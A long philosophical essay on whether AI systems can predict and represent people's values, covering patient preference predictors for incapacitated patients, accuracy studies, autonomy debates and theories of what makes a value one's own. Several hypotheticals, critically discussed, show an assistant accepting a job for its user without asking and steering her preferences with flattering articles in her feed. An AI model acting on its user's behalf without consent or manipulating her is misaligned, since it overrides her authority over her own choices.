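Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports an average accuracy of 70.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 68.3 to 72.7). In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five sample answers to 64 per cent with ten, then levelled off. GPT-4 did better when the two treatments differed more obviously, which is somewhat reassuring because it suggests the model was weighing the treatments' features. But it did worse when the options were finely balanced, which is when a family most needs help.

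The synthetic patients also had much the same preferences as each other, so GPT-4 could do well by learning what the typical patient wanted. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a 2026 follow-up by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, acknowledges this and examines the harder question of whether language models can predict individual choices when patients differ.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) examined people's decisions about which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. Language models given 20 of a person's decisions predicted the rest little better than models given none. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions got about 82 per cent right, or 76 per cent when people could also decline to choose. The examples therefore contained enough information about the individual, but the language models failed to use it. Allocating a kidney to a stranger differs from choosing one's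 own treatment, but the result is a reason not to assume that a language model is the best tool for learning from a short list of choices.

Sim and colleagues had fifteen adults in Singapore, all over 40, train an AI proxy for themselves. The participants told ACPAgent, a system running on GPT-4o, which daily activities mattered to them, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness with the family quarrelling at the bedside. In each one, they decided whether they would want CPR before seeing the agent's recommendation and its reasons. They could correct the agent before the next scenario.

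Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7 per cent. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the web page of a project to build a P4 at the National University of Singapore, cites this figure as the result of an early prototype. It isn't a measure of how often the agent predicted correctly, though. In nine of the 65 cases the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and she came round to its view after reading the reasons. The agent matched people's own first choices in only 56 cases. The participants' choices, which Sim and colleagues list in full, also make it possible to work out how a much simpler predictor would have done:

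| What matched | Cases out of 75 | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest choice in each scenario and the participant's first choice | 53 | 70.7 |
| The agent's recommendation and the participant's first choice | 56 | 74.7 |
| The agent's recommendation and the participant's view after reading its reasons | 65 | 86.7 |

Predicting the most common choice has an unfair advantage here, because that choice is drawn from the same 15 people whose decisions are being predicted. Even so, the agent's personal information helped it match only three more cases. Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, told Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* that he would caution against treating 86.7 per cent as a success, because high agreement can also reflect "acquiescence, automation bias, or simply an agreeable model". The nine changes of mind are a particular problem for using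 the method with incapacitated patients. Ana can't change her mind to agree with a recommendation while she is unconscious, so the figure that applies to her is closer to 75 per cent.

### Why nobody can check the answer

All these experiments tested predictions about people who could answer for themselves. A hospital would use a P4 for people who can't, and its accuracy for them is almost impossible to measure. Earp and colleagues give four reasons for this in their 2026 paper.

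Ana may have left no record of what she thought about ventilators, and her doctors can't ask her now. If they switch off the ventilator and she dies, she can't tell them whether they were right. If they keep it running and she recovers, her opinion may no longer be the one they were trying to predict. Months of illness may have changed what she thinks a life needs to contain, so she might sincerely say she is glad to be alive even if she would have refused the ventilator before she became ill.

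The last reason is the most troublesome, because even the best imaginable follow-up couldn't show whether the prediction was right. Substituted judgment means choosing what Ana would have chosen if she had been able to, and she never made that choice. When an assistant orders the wrong coffee, the user can soon correct it, but when a P4 wrongly predicts what a dying patient would have chosen, there may never be any sign of the mistake, either for the system or for the family.

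Earp and colleagues propose testing predictors on hypothetical scenarios, as researchers already do with relatives, and where possible on people who turn out to have been close to losing capacity. Researchers could compare a prediction based on earlier data with what the patient said shortly before losing capacity, and with what she says if she recovers. These tests are worth doing because they would at least show which of several methods is better. But healthy people who answer hypothetical questions are often imagining an illness they know little about. Preferences can also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable, but around 30 per cent of patients changed theirs in ways that were hard to foresee. A model could predict every answer Ana gave at 50 and still be wrong about what she would have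 said at 70, the day before her stroke.

Choosing a different standard doesn't help much. A doctor who asks what is best for Ana still needs to know how she would feel about being washed and fed, and can't ask her that either. Earp and colleagues conclude that we should compare the available methods and use the best approximation. That seems correct, provided nobody presents the approximation to Ana's family as her decision.

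### Annoni's objection

A prediction could be right and still not do what its supporters want. In BMJ's *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024), the philosopher Marco Annoni grants that a tool trained on a patient's data might predict her preferences better than her family can. He denies that following the prediction would respect her autonomy. Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues for this by asking what would follow if it did. The argument runs roughly like this:

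1. Suppose that giving an incapacitated patient the treatment her values favour respects her autonomy.
2. She doesn't choose the treatment, so it must be possible to respect someone's autonomy without any choice on her part, just by satisfying her presumed values.
3. If that is possible for patients who can't decide, it is possible for patients who can.
4. A doctor could then deceive a competent patient and still respect her autonomy, as long as the deception served her values.
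5. That is plainly wrong, so the supposition in the first step is false.

His example is a doctor who gives a competent patient a placebo without telling her. She is in pain, say, and the doctor has good reason to think she would rather feel better than know what is in the pill. If satisfying her presumed values were enough to respect her autonomy, the doctor would have respected it by deceiving her.

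Annoni still thinks other moral goods can justify using the P4, such as honouring what was distinctive about the patient and relieving her relatives of some of their burden. Ana's sister might follow the prediction as a way of treating Ana as the particular person she was, much as she might choose the music for Ana's funeral.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that the argument fails at the fourth step. Respecting autonomy requires different things in different circumstances. When a patient can decide, her present choice comes first, and deceiving her undermines her choice even if the deception fits her values. When she can't, others should look first to her advance directive, if she has one, and only then to the values they can infer. They add that they never equated autonomy with getting the preferred treatment, and that they were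 discussing respect for the autonomy Ana used to have.

This may not be enough to stop the slide. The patient who gets the placebo hasn't made any choice about placebos, because she doesn't know there is one to make. Her doctor could say that he is free to go by her values because she has no present choice for him to override. Ana's assistant could have said the same when it accepted the job before she had heard of the offer. If inferred values count whenever a present choice is missing, anyone can make them count by not telling the person that there is a choice.

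The reply works if the rule is slightly stronger, so that inferred values count only when the person *can't* choose. The doctor could have asked his patient about the placebo, so he can't rely on a guess under this rule. Earp and colleagues come close to it when they write that a competent person's decision should usually prevail where direct choice is possible. The rule lets a hospital use a P4 for the unconscious Ana without excusing her old assistant.

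Accepting this rule means conceding something to Annoni, however. The rule forbids the placebo even when the prediction about the patient is perfect, so the reason for it must be that the choice belongs to her, not that her values would otherwise go unsatisfied. When Ana is unconscious, she can't exercise that authority, and following her values protects something else. Earp and colleagues call it respect for her former autonomy and Annoni would call it honouring her identity, so much of this disagreement is about terminology.

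The name could still affect what happens to Ana. Doctors treat a competent patient's refusal as close to absolute. If following a prediction respects her autonomy, a predicted refusal may carry some of the same weight, and her sister would need a very strong reason to go against it. If following the prediction only honours her identity, her sister can more easily weigh the refusal against the chance that Ana will be comfortable and enjoy her music.

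Earp and colleagues also argue that Annoni's standard is too strict, because it would condemn advance directives, broad consent to research on stored tissue, repeat prescriptions and emergency treatment of unconscious patients. Most of these examples give their argument little support, because a person who signs a directive or agrees to let researchers use her tissue has done something to authorise what follows, even if she couldn't foresee the details. Emergency treatment is the exception, but the patient's interests alone can justify it. Annoni draws the same line in his rejoinder, quoted in Marchegiani's *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026). He cares whether the preferences were "directly expressed by the patient through some specific act of self-determination".

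The stronger rule is harder to apply when a patient could choose, but only with difficulty. A sedated patient might be able to answer if the doctors woke her. A patient with dementia might follow a conversation in the morning but not in the evening. As predictors improve, staff on a busy ward will find it easier to consult the model than to wait until morning, and "can't be asked" could come to mean "would take too long to ask". The distinction is clear enough in principle, but keeping to it would take a rule about how hard staff must try to ask the patient before they use the model.

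### Searching the record instead of simulating the patient

Marchegiani doubts that a P4 is useful even for patients who can't be asked. She argues that if a patient's data contain evidence of the patient's own views on the treatment, the family can read that evidence and the model is unnecessary. Without such evidence, she thinks the model is both unhelpful and misleading, because it will produce a confident answer anyway.

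She illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version, Alice wrote to a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A P4 trained on her messages might correctly predict that she wouldn't want life support. But the message is better evidence than the prediction, because it shows that she said this recently, in a serious conversation with someone she trusted, and fine-tuning loses those details.

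In another version, Alice never wrote anything relevant, and the P4 predicts from patterns in other people's writing that she would want to stay on life support. Her family can't tell this from the output, and researchers currently have no reliable way to trace the output back to particular messages.

In the most realistic version of the case, the evidence about Alice's values conflicts. For most of her life she belonged to a church that condemned withdrawing life support, and she often repeated its teaching. More recently she told a friend in private that she had begun to doubt the teaching, but she kept repeating it to her family because she feared their judgment. A fine-tuned model tends to reproduce whatever appears most often in its training data, so it would probably reproduce the church's teaching.

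Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool called the Patient Preference Retriever. The software first divides the patient's messages and records into short passages, keeping the date and source of each. It converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a doctor asks a question, the software turns it into two opposite statements, such as "I want to be kept alive with severe brain damage" and "I do not want to be kept alive with severe brain damage". It finds the passages closest in meaning to each statement and shows them word for word, with links to the originals. The family and the doctors interpret the passages.

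The tool would be much easier to check than a P4. If Ana's sister reads a message that begins "if I ever end up like Dad", she can see when Ana wrote it and may remember what happened that week. But the tool would intrude on privacy, as Marchegiani admits. A search for Ana's views on life support might also reveal an affair or a friend's illness to her family. Marchegiani suggests that somebody bound by confidentiality could read the results first.

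But retrieval doesn't remove the need to interpret. In Marchegiani's example output, the software lists Alice's registration as an organ donor among the signs that she might not want life support, and "My faith is a big part of who I am" among the signs that she might. Neither mentions life support. Someone can be happy to donate her organs and still want every chance of survival first. To sort these passages, the software has to make a small prediction about what Alice's values imply, and a grieving family may not notice this.

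The dilemma is also too simple, because much of the evidence about a person lies between a clear statement and nothing at all. Ana might never have written about ventilators, but she might have discharged herself early from hospital, refused help after an operation, and complained for years about how long her father was kept alive. Each is weak evidence alone, but a model might combine them better than her sister could, as de Font-Reaulx hopes to do when he infers one value from others. Marchegiani accepts in a note that a P4's accuracy without direct evidence is an empirical question. She adds that researchers should compare it with her search tool as well as with relatives, and that it would need to do better by a good margin to make up for being harder to check.

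Marchegiani is right to doubt one piece of evidence that supporters offer. Earp and colleagues cite the digital twins built by Park and colleagues, which had a normalised accuracy of about 85 per cent, as a sign that language models can infer preferences. Marchegiani replies that those twins were given the interview transcript to answer from, whereas a fine-tuned model wouldn't be. Her case is stronger than she makes it, because she takes 85 per cent to be the share of answers the twins got right, and that share was only about 69 per cent.

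Marchegiani applies the same argument to models trained on answers that a patient gives for that purpose. She argues that if a patient has already answered questions designed to bring out her values, the family should read the answers, and a model only adds complexity. But using answers about one set of dilemmas to make a choice in a new situation is difficult, and people may do it badly.

To find out, researchers would need to give one group of relatives the patient's own answers and another group the model's prediction. Suppose the model predicted 80 per cent of patients' choices correctly and unaided relatives predicted 60 per cent. If relatives who had read the answers also reached about 80 per cent, Marchegiani would be right that the model was an unnecessary step. If they stayed near 60, the model would be adding something that relatives couldn't get from reading the answers. Relatives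 who saw the prediction might also score below 80 per cent, because they could stick to their own view when the model was right.

### Whether the prediction should bind the family

Relatives may have good reasons not to follow a predictor's recommendation. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 surrogates, people who had made decisions for patients who couldn't. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they wouldn't use one, because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient rather than on what the patient would have chosen. Interviewees commonly said that surrogates should determine how the decision gets made. Some also feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minority groups.

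Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the opposite worry about an accurate P4. If everyone came to regard its output as the best possible substituted judgment, Ana's sister and her doctors might feel morally or even legally obliged to follow it instead of doing what they believed was best for her.

Defenders of the P4 can fairly reply that substituted judgment already requires Ana's sister to put aside her own preferences, and that a sister who can't bear to lose Ana may need a reminder. Someone who ignores good evidence of Ana's wishes because she wants more time with Ana isn't serving her by either standard.

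That argument supports requiring Ana's sister to consider the prediction and give a reason for departing from it, but it doesn't support making the prediction binding. A model that scored 80 per cent on hypothetical questions would still get one answer in five wrong, and nothing in the output would show whether its answer for Ana was one of them. Her sister might remember something missing from the model's data, such as a conversation in the car last spring that nobody wrote down.

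## When an inferred value is the person's own

Alice, the patient whose messages pointed both ways, kept repeating her church's teaching to her family after she had begun to doubt it. A model trained on those messages might predict exactly what she would say about life support at a family dinner, and still be wrong about what she valued. If a company advertises that its assistant "knows you", it could be claiming any of three things:

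- the model predicts what Ana does;
- the model states what Ana values;
- the value it states is truly hers.

An assistant can correctly predict what a person will do without identifying something she values. Suppose Ana smokes and has wanted to stop for years. The assistant predicts that she will buy a packet after work on Friday, and she does. It would be a mistake to infer that she values smoking, since she would never cite it as a reason for anything. If the assistant orders the cigarettes on Thursday to save her the walk, it does not help her, even though its prediction was correct.

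The same distinction arises in inverse reinforcement learning. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), the inferred reward function needs to match a person's real preferences if the goal is to learn what she prefers, but if the goal is only to imitate her, it just needs to help with the imitation.

Suppose Ana saves a third of her salary every month, as her father taught her. If the assistant asks why, she says sincerely that people should live below their means, so the assistant is right that she values thrift. But she started saving to please her father, and since he died, all she has felt about it is unease at the thought of stopping. She might one day conclude that thrift was his value and that she had only kept it up for his sake.

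Whether she would be right depends on what makes a value someone's own. Harry Frankfurt, Gary Watson and John Christman give three influential answers, and an assistant would need different evidence to apply each.

### Wanting to be moved by the desire

Frankfurt published his account in a 1971 essay, which Watson (1982) reprinted with an introduction in *Free Will*. Frankfurt starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug, to understand his patients better, without wanting to take it. Frankfurt is more interested in a stronger attitude, which he calls a second-order volition. A person has one when she wants a particular desire to move her to act.

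Frankfurt illustrates this with two drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug, also wants to abstain, and wants to act on the second desire. When he gives in, he can meaningfully say that the force moving him isn't his own. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same two desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. Course notes from Pomona College describe Frankfurt's third case, a willing addict who is delighted with his addiction. He would take the drug whatever he thought about it, but on Frankfurt's view he takes it freely. By this test, Ana's thrift is her own if she wants to be moved by her urge to save.

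All three addicts might buy the same drug on the same days, so an assistant can't use their purchases to tell them apart. It needs evidence of what they think about their own desires. Messages sometimes contain this, as when Ana writes that she wishes she could stop worrying about money, but most people write very little about which of their desires they would like to act on. Behaviour also provides a little evidence, because the unwilling addict tries everything he can think of to stop. If Ana buys nicotine patches, she probably doesn't want to act on her craving. But a wanton might also buy patches on a day when the wish to abstain was stronger.

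The best counterexample to Frankfurt comes from Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which the state conditions people from birth to enjoy the lives it assigns them. In his introduction, Watson asks whether those citizens might also have second-order volitions. They may want to be moved by the desires the state gave them, so they would pass Frankfurt's test, yet it seems wrong to call those values their own. Ana might also pass it after ten years of an assistant's encouragement.

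Watson also questions the authority of second-order desires. He argues that a second-order desire is just another desire, and a person could be as indifferent to it as the wanton is to his cravings. Frankfurt had answered that when someone commits herself decisively to a desire, no further question remains at any higher level. Watson thinks this either stops the questions arbitrarily or concedes that the authority comes from the commitment rather than from a higher-order desire. Frankfurt's later essays do emphasize commitment more. Scanlon describes them as coming to focus on whether the person identifies wholeheartedly with some of her attitudes rather than others.

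### Judging it good

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, proposes a different test, which separates wanting something from thinking it good. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. A squash player who is losing badly wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any value in the act, not even value that something else outweighs. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and aims she would set out, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as making for a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

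One of Watson's examples is very close to Ana's situation. Someone is reluctant to move away from her family and feels guilty when she thinks about it, but her reluctance comes entirely from her upbringing. On his account, she doesn't value staying, because she hasn't judged that she has a duty to stay or that staying would be good for her.

A language model would find this hard to detect, because people often express attitudes from their upbringing in the language of values. Watson's example is someone who says "divorce is wicked" but no longer sees any justification for staying married. If Ana writes "I couldn't do that to Mum", she may be stating a considered judgement or repeating what she learned as a child. Watson says that his distinction won't be easy to draw "in behavioral terms". Behaviour can count against a claim about Ana's values, since it would be odd to say that she values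 something that never inclines her to act, but it can't establish that she judges the thing good.

The assistant would therefore need Ana's calm judgements, along with some way of telling that they were calm. Dates and times might help. Watson describes desires that colour a person's judgement only while they last, so that she thinks the object worthwhile during the craving but not before or after it. If Ana praises life in the other city only in the hour after an argument with her mother, the assistant should be suspicious. (The digital twins that Zhang and Ma tested made poor use of dates, so this would take some work.)

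Judging something good may also not be enough to make it one's own. Suppose Ana believes, whenever she thinks about it calmly, that aid work abroad would be the most defensible life open to her, and this belief leads her to give money to a relief charity every month. But she has built her life around teaching and has no wish to change that. It would be strange to insist that aid work is more truly her value than teaching. Watson also admits in his later introduction that indoctrination is a problem for his own account. Huxley's citizens, for example, could calmly judge their lives to be good.

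### Accepting how it came about

Christman's test is based on the history of the desire. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 2020) quotes a version in which a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not result from something that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be at least minimally rational. The test handles *Brave New World* fairly well, because the conditioning that gives the citizens their desires also stops them from questioning it.

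Under this test, Ana's thrift is her own unless she would have objected to how it developed if she could have watched. Her father praised her when she saved her pocket money and went quiet when she spent it. She might not mind, since all parents teach their children something.

Ten years of an adult's messages contain almost nothing about what happened when she was eight. Even a complete film of her childhood would not be enough, because the test also requires knowing how she would react to the film. The assistant would have to predict that reaction, adding another inference to the one it was trying to check. It can much more easily examine values that it has influenced itself. If its designers kept a log of every suggestion it made about moving, they could show Ana the log and ask whether she minds.

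Christman's early test gives the wrong answer for some people who now embrace values they acquired in bad ways. Suppose a violinist's mother forced her to practise with threats. She would have resisted at the time if she could, and she still thinks her mother was wrong, but she now loves playing more than anything else. It is hard to believe that this love isn't hers. She would probably pass the test in Christman's later book, *The Politics of Persons*, where a person is autonomous if sustained self-reflection doesn't leave her alienated from her way of life. That test also doesn't require people to be able to give up their deepest commitments, which some could not realistically do.

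However, asking people to reflect may not give a reliable answer. Christman acknowledges in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that an account built on self-reflection seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Ana may not know how she would feel about the way she learned to save. This is a separate issue from whether she could spot a mistake in the assistant's account of how she learned.

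### One record, many explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that even a complete record of Ana's behaviour would not be enough for a designer to infer her values without asking her.

They divide a person into two parts. Her reward function, R, says how much she wants each outcome. Her planner, p, is whatever turns those wants into actions, including her habits, biases and mistakes. Together they produce her policy, π, which is what she does in every situation:

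p(R) = π

The AI knows the person's behaviour π and has to work out her planner p and reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it knows π perfectly, so it can predict everything she does and can learn nothing more by watching her. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. They do this in one line, by choosing a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour.

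Ana chose shorter hours over higher pay. Each row of this table explains her choice equally well, but the rows have different implications for the job offer.

| What Ana wants | How she chooses | What to do about the job |
|---|---|---|
| Time with her family | Sensibly | Decline it, so that she stays near her mother |
| Less time sitting down, because she has a bad back | Sensibly | Accept it if she would be on her feet |
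| Money | Badly, because she misread the pay rates | Accept it if it pays more |
| Nothing in particular | By ticking the first box on any form | Her wants give no answer |
| As little time with her family as possible | By always picking the option she likes least | Accept it, because it is far away |

More evidence could help show whether Ana refuses long hours because of her family or her bad back. If she still refused when offered a standing desk, her back would become a less likely explanation. But this inference assumes that she chooses sensibly. If she might be making mistakes, that refusal and every later choice could also be mistakes.

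The last row is the hardest to rule out, absurd as it seems, because reversing both what a person wants and how she pursues it leaves her behaviour unchanged. In the earlier formula for noisy choice, Ana chose the shorter hours with probability 0.8 when they were 1.39 units better for her than the money and β, her reliability, was 1. The probability is the same if the shorter hours are 1.39 units worse and β is −1, so that she tends to pick what is worse for her. If the same reversal applies to everything Ana does, the two descriptions give the same probabilities for every choice she will ever make.

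Preferring the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor, does not settle what Ana wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it. Any program that explains all of Ana's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it. Saying that she wants nothing and simply behaves this way adds almost nothing to that minimum, and neither does saying that at every moment she wants to do exactly what she does.

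A realistic explanation has to contain much more, because it must specify how much each of Ana's errors affects each of her choices. For example, thinking of an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, can change how much people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full explanation would have to include such details. The simplest explanation is therefore unlikely to describe Ana in a way that anybody would recognise. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one, because it only adds two minus signs.

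Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results about the empty and reversed explanations for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Their claim that the realistic explanation is more complicated is a conjecture, but a convincing one. The evidence on human biases supports it, as does the fact that many people have tried and failed to find a simple account of rationality. The reversed explanation causes trouble even without this conjecture. An assistant that put no limits on how irrational Ana might be could do her great harm, because whatever it did, some possible set of wants would make the result at least half as bad as the worst it could have done.

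### Who breaks the tie

People constantly work out what others want, and they often reach the same answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation or from a preference for simplicity. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which wants are plausible.

For example, a designer might assume that regret signals a mistake. If Ana then writes, "I can't believe I turned that money down," the assistant will lean towards the third row of the table. If the designer instead assumes that adults nearly always choose what suits them, the assistant will treat the message as grumbling and conclude that she values the time more.

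Standard methods make such assumptions whenever they specify how people choose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly how much ambiguity remains under several popular models of choice, and which errors in a model would still let the inference succeed. This helps an engineer judge how much could go wrong, but someone still has to decide which model fits Ana. If she resolves every Monday to stop smoking and buys cigarettes every Friday, a model that assumes she is consistent over time can't represent her as simply changing her mind.

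It might help to look at how a person reached a decision as well as what she decided. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand, who will lose only if her opponent, Bob, holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and she stays in the game. She may want the money and think the odds on the cards favour her, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. If someone could read her thinking as computer code, they could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she hoped to win or lose. They would have to be sure what each part of the code meant, which is much harder with a brain.

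Ana's explanation of her reasons is the nearest thing to her code, and it would be far better evidence than another year of receipts. Believing it still requires assuming that she knows her reasons and reports them honestly, but most people would happily assume this.

A language model has an advantage here because it learns from human writing, which is full of judgements about what people wanted and where they went wrong. It would hardly ever suggest that Ana dislikes her family and always picks the option she likes least. In practice this may rule out most absurd explanations. But the assumptions that rule them out come from the people who wrote the training text and those at the company that later adjusted the model, who may not interpret Ana as she or her family would.

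Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Other studies found that people disagree about which choices are rational, and that some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. A description of Ana's values therefore also reflects whoever interpreted her. One designer might read her reluctance to leave her mother as fear, another as devotion. Letting Ana choose the assumptions herself would be better, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem, because even the order of the questions can affect how people describe their values.

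The choice of explanation matters most when the assistant has influenced Ana. Suppose the flattering articles it put in her feed have made her want to move to the other city. One explanation is that she still chooses sensibly and now values living there. Another is that her values haven't changed and the assistant has overridden them. Both fit her behaviour. A designer who assumes that people always choose sensibly will always reach the first explanation and mistake the assistant's manipulation for good service.

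### When there is no value to find yet

All of this assumes that Ana already values one thing more than another, even if nobody can tell which. Sometimes she may not value either one more until she chooses. Watson points out that people often ask what is most worth doing, and so form values about options they had never wanted before. Ana may have no view about life in the other city until she gets the offer and thinks about it.

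Predictions can also create the preferences they are supposed to detect. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) describes how this could happen on a streaming service. A viewer only half enjoys the films the service recommends, but she keeps watching them because searching for something better takes time. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, so she gradually comes to like that sort of film. The service's predictions become more accurate because her taste has moved towards them.

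The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some choices remain unsettled even when a person knows everything relevant about her options. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, illustrates her view with someone choosing between working as a musician and as an accountant. Music offers more artistic pleasure and accounting offers more financial security, and neither seems better overall. They don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, adding $500 a year to the accountant's salary would make accounting the better choice, but it might not. Chang calls such options "on a par".

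When options are on a par, the existing reasons don't settle the choice. Chang thinks a person can then commit to one option by putting herself behind some feature of it, which gives her a new reason to choose it. She can also drift, picking an option without committing to it. Ana's offer may be a choice of this kind, with better work in one city and her mother in the other. If she commits to teaching, she gains a reason to go that she didn't have before.

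An assistant would find it very hard to recognise such cases from behaviour. In Villiger's example, tennis and football are on a par for someone. If she commits to tennis, she will keep choosing it and look like someone who always preferred it. If she drifts, she may play tennis one week and football the next, and look as though she doesn't care. Suppose Ana's assistant calculates that she leans towards the job by 52 per cent to 48, and accepts it for her. If the options were on a par, the assistant has supplied the slight preference for teaching rather than discovered it.

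Chang's view is controversial. Other philosophers think that choices are hard because the person doesn't know enough, because words like "better" are vague, or because some values can't be compared at all. The $500 test can't rule out the first explanation. Someone who can't tell which of two large jars contains more coins will still be unsure after adding a coin to one of them, even though one jar does contain more. If Ana's uncertainty is like that, a good enough model could identify the better option before she does. Villiger suggests that designers could have an AI flag a possible case of parity when the values at stake differ in kind, neither option is better in every respect, and the data fit several explanations. That would be a sensible precaution whichever theory is right, since the assistant has a reason to hesitate under all of them.

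### Experiences that change what a person values

L. A. Paul raises a different problem, about experiences that nobody can evaluate in advance. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. Paul argues that people can learn what this is like only by doing it, so they can't know beforehand how much they will value it. It may also change their other values, so that someone who loved parties might come to prefer quiet evenings at home with family.

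Villiger considers whether a P4, the proposed predictor of patients' choices, could help with such a decision. It might count the baby videos Ana watches and the photographs she takes of her friends' children, and read what she has written about parenthood. To predict anything from these data, the P4 needs a generalisation, such as "people who watch more baby videos value parenthood more", which comes from other people's lives. It could instead use a pattern from Ana's own life, such as a tendency to enjoy whatever she has written about warmly. But that pattern comes from other experiences, and parenthood may be unlike any of them. Villiger concludes that the prediction rests either on other people's values or on Ana's values about something else, so it doesn't show how much she herself values parenthood.

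This doesn't quite follow. A doctor who tells Ana that a drug will ease her pain is also generalising from other patients, but the relief will be Ana's. If a model correctly predicts that she would love being a parent, it has predicted something about her, whatever method it used. Villiger has better grounds for doubting that anyone could make the prediction reliably, since one parent's score of six out of seven may not mean what Ana would mean by six. He is also right that she couldn't learn from the model why she would value being a parent.

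His strongest point holds even if the predictions are perfect. Suppose the model shows that a life with a child is worth 3 out of 10 by Ana's present values and 9 by the values she would have as a parent, and that a life without one is worth 5 by both. If the assistant gives the two sets of values equal weight, having a child scores 6 and it recommends having one. If it gives her present values three-quarters of the weight, having a child scores 4.5 and it recommends against. The right weights depend on how much Ana *should* care about what she would later come to want. No fact about her behaviour determines that, so an assistant that acts without asking has to decide it for her.

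Ana might get to know her future self by talking to a digital twin that had been through simulated parenthood. Villiger doubts this would help more than talking to a real parent who used to be much like her, and it is hard to see why it would.

### Predicting the commitment

A defender of the assistant could accept Chang's account and reply that commitments are predictable too. Ana has faced conflicts between work and family before. If she has committed to family each time, a good model could predict that she will do so again, and the assistant could act on the commitment she is about to make.

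This reply works well for commitments that already exist. If Ana decided years ago to be someone who stays close to her mother, and she still stands by that, her decision is a fact that a model can learn. The two jobs may then no longer be on a par for her. The reply is also reasonable if she would only have drifted into one of the jobs, because she loses little when the assistant's arbitrary pick replaces her own, unless she minds who picks.

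It fails for a commitment Ana hasn't made yet. Her sister may be certain that Ana will promise to look after her dog, but Ana has no obligation to the dog until she promises. Similarly, on Chang's view, committing to teaching gives Ana a new reason to take the job. If the assistant accepts before she commits, it acts without that reason, however confident its prediction that she would have supplied it. Kozlovski says that in hard choices people are authors rather than detectives. The comparison is a good one, because correctly guessing an author's next chapter doesn't write it. Kozlovski also says that people who delegate hard choices become "marionettes of an artificial master", which is an exaggeration, since someone who hands over one hard choice still has plenty of others to make.

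Ana's later happiness wouldn't show that the assistant had found the right answer either. Suppose it accepts the job for her, she moves, and within a year she is devoted to her students and says she puts teaching first. If it had declined, she might have been just as devoted to her life near her mother. If she would sincerely endorse whichever life the assistant picked, her endorsement isn't evidence of whether it found a value she already had or gave her a new one.

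## Whether people can check a model of their own values

Before the assistant acts on its model of Ana, its designers could show her the model and ask whether it is right. This seems the obvious test, since Ana has known herself longer than anyone else has. If the model describes her as someone who puts teaching above money, and she says, "Yes, that's me," most people would consider the description confirmed.

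If a person accepts an assistant's description of her values, her "yes" is stronger evidence that the description is right the less likely she would be to accept a wrong one. Suppose half of the assistant's descriptions are right, and she accepts 90 per cent of those. If she accepts only 10 per cent of the wrong ones, then 90 per cent of the descriptions she accepts are right. If she accepts 70 per cent of the wrong ones, only 56 per cent of those she accepts are right, which is little better than the 50 per cent that were right before she was asked.

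### Twenty people and a portrait of their values

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat for several weeks with a chatbot called Day. Each person sent it about 160 messages, mostly about ordinary things like work, dinner and exams. Day's instructions didn't mention values. The participants also filled in a standard questionnaire, which uses 57 questions answered from 1 to 6 to score 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and security. An AI then used only each person's chats to answer the questionnaire as that person.

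The AI also wrote answers in each person's voice to questions such as what the wealthy owe to society. Participants rated four unlabelled answers by how much each one sounded like them.

| What the AI based the answer on | Average rating, as a percentage of the scale |
|---|---|
| The person's chats | 77% |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 73% |
| Random values | 51% |
| The opposite of the person's apparent views | 35% |

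People could clearly tell a portrait of themselves from its opposite. But answers generated from random values still scored around the middle of the scale, partly because they were pleasant and vague enough to suit almost anyone. One man gave full marks to both his own portrait and its opposite, explaining that they didn't contradict each other. An assistant's real mistakes will usually be harder to spot than a complete reversal.

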